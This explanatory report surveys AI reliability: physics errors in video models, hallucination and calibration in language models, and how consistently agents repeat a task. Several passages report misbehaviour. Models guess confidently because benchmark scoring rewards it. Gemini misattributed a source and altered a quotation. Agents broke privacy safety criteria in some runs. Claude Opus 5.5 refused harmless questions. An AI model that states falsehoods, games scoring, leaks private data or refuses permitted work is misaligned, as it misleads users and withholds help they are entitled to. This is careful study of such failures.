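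To check the measurements, Gao and colleagues made 480 simple animations with correct physics, which averaged 97.5 for physics. The formulas therefore work, though objects are easier to track in a simple animation than in a realistic video. The exam's physics scores ranked pairs of clips in the same order as a human rater 52% of the time. Two human raters agreed with each other only 57% of the time, so people aren't a very reliable guide to physical accuracy either.

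### Do video models learn physical laws?

The training objective probably explains some of these errors. A video model learns by reducing its average error over the whole picture. A falling ball may fill a thousandth of the picture, so putting it slightly too high adds almost nothing to that average. Researchers disagree about whether more training of this kind would eventually teach models the laws of physics.

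In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models from scratch on simulated shapes that moved and collided, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models predicted motion almost perfectly for speeds and sizes within the range of their training videos. They failed outside that range, and making them larger or adding more data of the same kind didn't help. They seemed to copy the nearest training example. For instance, when a model trained only on slow and fast balls was given a ball moving at medium speed, it tended to generate video in which the ball sped up or slowed down towards a speed from the training data.

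Google DeepMind researchers are more optimistic. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on visual tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. In one, the model had to animate a red dot moving through a maze to a green dot without crossing a wall. Within ten tries, Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a 5 × 5 grid, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about six months earlier. The paper also shows examples of Veo 3 handling buoyancy, air resistance and reflections, but the researchers didn't measure how accurate the physics was.

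Veo 3 may not be very reliable at mazes, because its 78% success rate within ten tries could mean that each try succeeds only 14% of the time. Google's system also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and that model may have supplied the answers to some tasks, such as Sudoku. For the mazes, the researchers checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably find the path from the image alone.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Kang and colleagues also found that models got better at new combinations of familiar objects when their training videos covered more combinations. A maze is a new arrangement of a familiar dot, walls and path, whereas predicting the motion of a ball at a speed far from any in the training videos requires a rule that holds beyond the examples.

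*TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with current models and everyday scenes. It paired each of 80 tasks, such as driving in a nail, with the usual tool, two unusual tools that would work (a heavy book, say) and two that wouldn't. The models had to show what would happen, using prompts that didn't reveal the answer. People then scored each clip against a checklist, which included whether the object ended up in the right state and whether the movement was continuous. The table gives the average share of checklist items that the clips got right.

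| Model | Usual tool | Unusual tool that works | Tool that can't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Veo 3.1 | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| Wan 2.2 | 51% | 28% | 30% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 47% | 34% | 20% |

Every model did much worse with unfamiliar tools. In one example, a walnut cracks open although the tool is too soft to break it. Telling Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 the outcome in advance hardly changed their results. Li and colleagues think models default to an object's most common use, which resembles the copying that Kang's team found. But the models were also worse at showing the requested tools and scenes, so poor physics explains only part of the drop.

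The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models have learned patterns that usually go along with physical laws, such as objects mostly falling, but that nothing in the models enforces those laws. This seems right for current models and fits the free-fall clips, in which the ball falls but at the wrong speed. It is still unknown whether a model could learn the laws just by watching more video. The survey suggests that models may need to act on the world and observe the results, as children do with toys.

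### Faces, writing and numbers

All the frames of a single clip can influence one another, which helps a face stay the same. But a film has many shots, and each usually comes from a separate run that starts from new noise. If the prompt describes a character only as "a man in his thirties", many faces would fit, and each run may produce a different one. DoNews reports that creators have complained about a lead actor looking like a different person in the next shot.

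Reference images help narrow down how an object can look, but models don't copy them exactly. When DoNews supplied pictures of the characters and props for a scene at a fruit stall, Kling 4.0 gave a set of scales a green base and changed its reading, while Seedance 2.5 turned a U-shaped magnet into a round one. Wan 3.0 was the best at matching the images, but the flesh of a melon still changed from white to red partway through its video.

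Written text fails for a different reason. A distortion that leaves a leaf recognizable can turn a letter into a different letter or into no letter at all. Compression makes this worse. In Wan 2.1, each patch covers 16 × 16 pixels over about four frames, so a whole character on a distant sign may have to fit into one patch. DoNews describes creators who often get gibberish on shop signs. In its own dance test, Vidu Q4 Preview garbled a neon sign that was supposed to read "AI Boss".

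Extra objects are also common. Bansal and colleagues show a Sora clip in which the number of oranges changes as someone juggles them. In the Einsia exam, some models added spheres to a scene about electric charge, and in a fight scene that DoNews generated, a pair of glasses grew an extra arm in mid-air. This probably happens because these models keep no explicit record of which objects are in the scene, a limitation that *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) also describes. When two oranges cross, the nearby pixels are consistent with either two or three oranges emerging.

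Video models are getting better at showing the right number of objects. Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 pictures of one to nine animals and had it line them up in a row. Within ten tries, it produced the right number up to 93% of the time, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. But a reliable model would get such an easy task right every time.

### Clips that don't follow the request

In January 2026 the news organisation The Markup and its partner CalMatters tested whether video models could produce particular dances. *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) describes nine prompts, including the Macarena, the chicken dance, a TikTok dance called the Renegade and the bird dance of the Cahuilla Band of Indians. Each prompt described one dancer, a setting and a fixed camera. The reporters sent each prompt once to Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3,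 and got 36 clips.

A reviewer marked each clip pass or fail on six points: whether the person danced at all, did the requested dance, kept the same appearance and moved realistically, and whether the setting and the camera matched the prompt. A second reviewer helped where needed, and dancers who knew the cultural dances judged the clips of them.

Thirty-five of the 36 clips showed someone dancing, but none showed the requested dance. The remaining clip, from Kling, showed the lower half of a person doing side lunges. Eleven clips also had faults in appearance or movement, such as limbs that melted and re-formed, though these were rarer and milder than in the reporters' first tests in late 2024. Veo's attempt at a modern dance exercise showed the wrong movement, though a choreographer called it "staggeringly lifelike".

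The test was small and used no reference images. The reporters wrote the prompts to suit Sora 2's guidelines, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage. Still, if the models got such dances right one time in ten, the chance of all 36 clips failing would be only about 2%. Detailed step-by-step instructions produced no better results than simple prompts.

Video models probably get specific dances wrong partly because the captions they learn from are too general. If most training clips of dancing have captions like "a woman dances in a studio", a model can learn what dancing looks like without learning how the Macarena differs from other dances. Rare dances are harder still because few clips show them.

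Newer models may be better at following a list of moves. In November, DoNews asked video models for a dance with nine described moves, such as sliding on one knee. The videos from Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 included essentially all of them, while Kling 4.0's left one out. These moves were probably easier than a traditional dance, since most people could do them from the description.

The same models had trouble with smaller actions. DoNews asked for a video of a woman who winds spaghetti around a fork, eats it and pulls out an empty fork. In the Seedance and Wan clips, the fork turned in pasta that was already wound. In Vidu's, the pasta lay loose on the plate and suddenly curled when the woman raised her fork. Kling's clip looked natural but skipped the winding.

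### What retries cost

Users deal with all these faults by regenerating a shot until it comes out right. This takes fairly little effort for one shot, but a film needs many. If 70% of a model's clips are usable and a scene needs ten shots, the chance that all ten are usable on the first try is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

With up to three tries per shot, the chance of getting all ten shots rises to about 76%. If the user keeps trying until every shot works, the scene takes about 14 clips on average. At Wan 3.0's price of 1.2 yuan per second for 1080p, ten 10-second shots would cost 120 yuan without failures and an average of about 171 yuan with retries. If only 20% of clips were usable, the average would be 600 yuan. Someone also has to watch every clip and decide whether it is usable.

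DoNews says it spent about 100 yuan on a few clips, and that ordinary users can't afford repeated attempts. The outlet's test was small and used elaborate prompts chosen to be difficult, so it doesn't show a typical cost or failure rate.

The calculation also assumes that every try has the same chance of success. More tries won't help with a dance the model never gets right. In a sequence, each clip has to match the shots around it, including the actor's face and the props, so a clip that is fine by itself may still be unusable.

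## Why models state falsehoods

A false sentence is harder to spot than a garbled shop sign in a video because it looks just like a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Unlearned, unrecalled and misreported facts

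A model may get a fact wrong because it never learned the fact, learned it but fails to recall it, or misreports a document it was given. (It may also repeat a user's mistake out of sycophancy.) These errors look the same to the user but have different remedies. More training data helps with unlearned facts but does little for misreported ones.

Models probably never learned Kalai's birthday, since few web pages mention it. Failures of recall are harder to identify, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model has stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply the missing name or date when given the original text up to the point where the fact appears. They then asked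 ordinary questions about the same fact, in different wordings and in both directions ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?").

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. They had particular trouble with obscure facts and reversed questions, though they could often pick the right answer to a reversed question from a list. Across the study's 13 models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model couldn't recall directly. The definitions make recall look somewhat worse than it is, because a model had to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as stored, but had to answer all four questions correctly for it to count as known.

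Models also make mistakes about text they have just received. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the common term "faithfulness errors" for conflicts with the supplied text or instructions, and "factuality errors" for conflicts with what is known about the world.

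### Why rare facts go wrong

Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training would lead models to make false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. A model can learn the patterns of grammar and spelling and apply them to sentences it has never seen. But because birthdays follow no pattern, all 365 dates look equally plausible if someone's birthday isn't in the training text.

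Their proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of true statements and random errors, and software labels a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share mislabelled) − V/E − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false, V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text. For an unknown birthday, V is 1 and E is 364. The model gives every date the same probability, so the software labels them all the same way and is wrong half the time. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is just what one would expect from guessing among 365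 dates.

To work out how often a model faces such a question, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Corrections in the full theorem lower this figure to about 19% for a billion training statements.

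The theorem applies only to base models whose probabilities match their training text. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate, because a program could answer a fixed list of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. *Innovation* (2026) objects to the definition of a fact in Kalai and Vempala's original 2024 version, which is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. Under that definition, a model trained only on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The 2025 version avoids most of this problem because it lets researchers define the set of errors as they like.

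The results of Calderon and colleagues are a more serious challenge. If the best models have stored nearly all the facts in a test, missing facts can't explain most of their errors on it. But that test covered only facts found in Wikipedia, and much of what people ask about, such as a small company's prices, appears in few places or none. Rarity also seems to affect how well models recall the facts they have stored. The best models stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of the obscure ones was often more than 25 percentage points lower.

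### Why tests reward guessing

A model that can't recall a fact could say it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think models often guess instead because most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used this scoring. A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, and even a 1% chance makes guessing the better choice.

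Now suppose a wrong answer costs a penalty of L points. A guess with probability p of being right earns, on average,

p − L(1 − p)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right, p, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

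OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses two models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to show how much the choice matters.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, o4-mini wins, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

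Kalai and colleagues propose that ordinary benchmarks state the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

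One simple remedy is to have the model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagree. In tests under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared only about the leaderboard would reject it. When the question stated the penalty for wrong answers, the remedy improved every model's score.

A stated penalty may not change much by itself. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four small open models at three stages of training. When told to abstain unless they were at least 75% likely to be right, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. The wording of the prompt therefore affected abstention much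 more than the threshold did. The models also declined many questions they could have answered, since they got 35% to 61% right when told never to abstain.

Moon's models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger models in the *Nature* study did respond to the penalty. Moon's models also had not been trained under such scoring, and Kalai and colleagues expect most of the benefit to come from that training. Still, a model can follow a threshold only if it can estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right.

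### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. The table shows two imaginary models that each give 100 answers at three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, calibrated model | Right, overconfident model |
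|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 60 |

The overconfident model's confidence is too high by 10, 20 and 30 points, an average of 20. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error. Overconfidence is a problem for anyone who trusts the answers the model gives with 90% confidence, because 40 of those 100 are wrong.

A base model can be calibrated and still produce so many falsehoods because calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gives every birthday guess a confidence of 1 in 365 is perfectly calibrated and almost always wrong. It gives each made-up date a suitably low probability, but the software that generates text has to pick one.

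Post-training can damage calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and much less well afterwards. Moon found a similar effect in all four small models tested. Training on human or AI preferences raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 percentage points on average, while their accuracy barely changed. The probabilities were still informative, however, and a simple mathematical correction to them removed most of the effect.

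### Recall tests in late 2026

SimpleQA has become less useful for comparing the best systems. OpenAI reported in 2025 that some models scored nearly 100% on it, presumably with web search. AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, is a harder test of what a model can recall without looking anything up. It gives no penalty for declining to answer but subtracts a point for each wrong answer (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The original version has 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One asks for the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase. The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

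When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. Scores have risen quickly since then. The shares of wrong and declined answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and net score.

| Model | Results as of | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
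|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The December result comes from Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that removed questions most models could answer. Most models score lower on it, so the table probably understates the latest improvement. The models in the table made fewer errors mainly because they had learned or could recall more facts. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the share of wrong answers halved, but the share of questions declined or answered partly right stayed at 9%. When Fable 5.2 didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer more than half the time, rather than declining or giving a partly right answer, despite instructions not to guess.

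Artificial Analysis calls that last proportion the "hallucination rate". Fable 5.2's rate is about 57% (12 out of 21), which doesn't mean that 57% of its answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Its net score is below the top three, so it can have got at most about two thirds of the questions right, and it must have declined or only partly answered about a third. It is the better choice for someone who would much rather have no answer than a wrong one. A low rate is not a sign of knowledge, since the third-lowest rate belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that surely knows far less than the leaders.

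*KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, shows the same trade-off. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of its questions, but Llama declined 31% and got 30% wrong, while Gemma declined under 3% and got 59% wrong. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half. An assistant that declined this often in everyday use would make few mistakes, but many people would stop asking it questions.

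Automatic marking adds some error to all these figures. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out, a program that looks for an exact match will mark a correct answer wrong if the answer uses a name missing from the answer key. Most newer tests use a language model as the marker, which reduces this problem, but the model also makes mistakes.

### Summaries and news answers

Knowing more facts doesn't necessarily make a model better at reporting what a document says. The software company Vectara measures this by having models summarise articles and using another model to find statements that the articles don't support. On its original set of short articles, the best models made such statements in only about 1% of summaries. On the longer and harder articles Vectara introduced in November 2025, the best model's rate was 3.3%, and several leading reasoning models exceeded 10%.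 Few models declined to summarise more than a small share of the articles. Reasoning models may do worse because they add their own conclusions, which is useful in mathematics but not in a summary. These results are a year old, and many newer models were still missing from the leaderboard in May 2026, according to CodingFleet (2026).

The largest study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

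They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), including missing sources and sources that don't support the claim. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of the answers, and missing context affected 14%. The assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The other three assistants had significant problems in 30% to 37% of theirs.

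The 20% figure is much closer to the share of false answers than the headline 45%, which is often misquoted as that share. The test made sourcing unusually difficult, because each question asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. The journalists may also have been strict, because they were judging how assistants treated their own organisations' work. However, many of the questions came from real audiences. Answers about fast-moving stories were the worst. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of the answers about the earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

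In the BBC's part of the study, the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. No third round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026.

Other tests from 2026 suggest that chatbots are now fairly good at rejecting known falsehoods. In August, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots debunked most of these stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Debunking a well-known false story is easier than summarising today's news, because fact-checkers have often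 already written about the story. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but still lent legitimacy to conspiracy theories through poor context and judgment.

### Invented citations

Models can easily invent citations. The format is regular enough for a model to learn, but each combination of authors, title and year is an arbitrary fact that may appear only a few times in the training text. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that don't exist.

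In the same year, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected court decisions from around the world about filings with AI-invented material, and his database passed 500 cases in November 2025. The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because it includes only cases that a court noticed and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

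In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers (roughly 1%) accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Reviewers had missed them all, although anyone could have found them by looking up the titles.

### What search and training can fix

Web search helps most with facts that a model never learned or can't recall, because the model only has to copy the answer from a page. A program can check whether a cited case or article exists, but checking whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for is much harder.

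The EBU study has examples of both problems. When asked whether Turkey is in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article about a nonexistent EU policy, Press Gazette reported. A link checker would catch this. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its answer to a Radio France programme but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The programme was real but satirical, and Gemini changed the wording of a quotation from it. To catch all these errors, a checker would have to watch the video, find the original programme and recognise that it was satire.

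Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Kalai and colleagues note that search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing useful and the test gives no credit for admitting it, guessing is still the model's best strategy.

Developers can train models to decline, but what the models learn may be fragile. Moon trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer only when an estimate of its chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to over 93%. A separate program that estimated the chance of a correct answer and withheld doubtful ones worked better, but it could fail on questions unlike those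 used to set it up. Moon set it up with ordinary trivia and then applied it to questions about more obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75%, it let through so many wrong answers that declining every question would have scored higher. When Moon set it up with the obscure subjects and applied it to trivia, it was cautious, but at a threshold of 50% it still scored higher than models that had only been offered "I abstain" as a reply.

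A more radical approach is to have models memorise fewer facts, so that they depend on the documents they receive. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that when such models could decline to answer, their accuracy on the questions they did answer was on average 17 percentage points higher than an ordinary model's. They also answered slightly more questions correctly overall.

### Is hallucination now a minor fault?

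Monperrus (2026) checked what 29 models wrote about his own life and found no false statements from several of them, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is only weak evidence that the best models have nearly solved the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much older and weaker model, also had a perfect record, so the test was probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones, and it covered only one professor's biography.

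Models are largely reliable on well-known facts. They seldom get a country's capital wrong, and a model with web search can find most facts that are clearly stated on a good page. They are less reliable on obscure facts without search, where the best model on AA-Omniscience still gets 12% of questions wrong and declines or partly answers 9%. The best evidence on news and summaries is from 2025. Current models are probably better, but nobody has repeated the large study to measure by how much.

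How much an error rate matters also depends on the length of the text. If each claim in a 40-claim briefing has a 1% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, the briefing has a 33% chance of containing at least one false claim.

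## Getting the same task right every time

A model that answers a question correctly today may get it wrong tomorrow. This matters little to someone who reads every answer before using it. But a company whose agent processes a thousand refunds overnight needs nearly all of them to be right, and a benchmark average doesn't show whether they will be.

### Why the same question gets different answers

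The most obvious cause of inconsistent answers is random sampling, since one different token near the start can lead to a different solution. But answers still vary at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token.

The reason is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. Servers run many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can be enough to change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. Rabanser,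 Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, and attribute the remaining variation to effects like these.

The wording of a request also affects the result. "Leaving on Friday AM" and "departing Friday morning" mean the same thing but consist of different tokens, so they lead to different probabilities for the output. An agent also depends on websites and other software, which may be slow one day or return results in a different order.

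### Counting only unbroken success

Programmers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The stricter pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model gets each attempt right 97% of the time and the attempts are independent, its pass@4 is over 99.99%, but its pass^4 is 0.97⁴, or about 89%, and its pass^50 is about 22%.

Pass@k suits work that a program can check, such as a formal proof. If nobody checks the results, every failure counts. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on business software, reports pass^5 but not pass@k, because engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than whether one of many retries succeeds.

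To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times, count the c successes and calculate

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the share of choices of k runs that contain only successes. With five successes in six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of them leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 1/3. The shortcut (5/6)⁴ gives 0.48. This shortcut is too high on average, and the similar one for pass@k is too low.

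### Why real runs are not independent

Two models can both succeed 97% of the time but fail in different ways. One might always fail the same 3 tasks out of 100, while the other has a 3% chance of failing any task on each attempt. The first model's pass^50 is 97%, and the second's is 22%. Users of the first model can learn which tasks to avoid, but retrying those tasks is pointless. Retrying nearly always works with the second model, but users can't predict when they will need to.

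Real models are somewhere in between. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent based on the mid-range model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 scenarios. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall score hardly changed between runs (the standard deviation was under 1 point out of 100). In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents make programs run faster, agents' total scores varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, but an agent's score on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. A steady leaderboard score can therefore hide unsteady results on individual tasks, because gains on some tasks largely cancel out losses on others.

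Variation between runs can be large enough to change how good an agent looks. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that the best of four runs beat the average for all 76 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark it tested. The best run will always beat the average if scores differ, but for one combination on a set of SWE-bench problems the gap was 19.4 points.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Multiplying their error rates therefore makes a pair of agents look safer than it is. For example, if a second agent checks the first one's work and each misses 10% of errors, multiplying gives 1% of errors getting past both, but that figure is correct only if the agents miss errors independently.

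### Everyday errands, three times each

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured repeatability on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. The tasks were based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. In a typical task, the agent must search through about 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. It passes only if it meets every criterion for correctness and safety. The November version covered 53,100 attempts by 12 models, and the December revision covers 84,600 attempts by 19 models, most of them in five scaffolds.

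The agents succeeded in 42.9% of all attempts. Given three attempts at a task, they succeeded at least once 59.9% of the time but all three times only 26.5% of the time. The figures for GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest average score, show that attempts at the same task are far from independent.

| GPT-6 Astra | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 62.5% | 62.5% |
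| At least one of three | 75.1% | 94.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Astra is twice as repeatable as it would be if its attempts were independent, but retries also help it much less than they would in that case. It fails about a quarter of the tasks three times in a row.

Strict marking explains part of these low scores. In one task, the agent has to recommend a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach and afford, and name the files that determined the budget and timing. The agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220, and 518 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. The request did ask for the files, but a user who only wanted a restaurant would have been satisfied with 98% of the answers. More worryingly, 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion broke a safety criterion, which might require an agent to keep private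 information out of an email.

The marking also contains mistakes. A language model marked 90 of the 100 tasks and agreed with people on 89.9% of the individual criteria they checked. The median task has seven or eight criteria, so an occasional wrong verdict could make an agent look inconsistent when only the marking changed. Koc and colleagues also say their records don't show which attempts were retries. Archived results reproduce the published pass rates for 79 of the 94 combinations of model and scaffold. Reproducing the other 15 requires records that the researchers haven't released.

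### An exam of easy questions

Agents can fail a messy task for many reasons. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) removes most of them by asking single questions that people typically answer in about a minute. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

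The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 such prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original prompt and three variants, with changes such as different names, reordered clauses or a new picture layout. The variants require the same skill as the original, though the answer may change.

Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times without tools. The main score, "family pass^4", is the chance that four attempts at each of a family's four prompts are all correct, which means 16 right answers. It is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 values, so a single mistake lowers it sharply. If a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right, three prompts score 1 and the fourth scores 1/3, so the family scores 1/3.

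| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
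| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average family score, which requires every answer in a family to be right, was 85.8%. Small differences on single attempts become large ones under that requirement. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on families. Some of that gap comes from Opus 5.5 refusing to answer harmless questions 1.6% of the time, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

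Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because nearly every model got at least one of the 16 attempts in every family right. That is a very low standard, since someone guessing at random among four plausible numbers of mugs would get at least one of 16 attempts right 99% of the time. The researchers' own breakdown suggests that lack of ability plays a larger part. Across the models, about half of the lost family points came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the other half came from prompts it got right only some of the time.

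When GPT-6.2 Astra fails, it is almost always on prompts it fails repeatedly. Its score barely changes whether a prompt counts as solved after one success in four attempts or only after four, so it must have failed about 11 of the 544 prompts nearly every time and answered the rest correctly nearly every time. Running it several times and taking the most common answer would hardly help. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite mostly fails prompts that it answers correctly on other attempts, so it would gain a lot from a way to pick out its correct answers.

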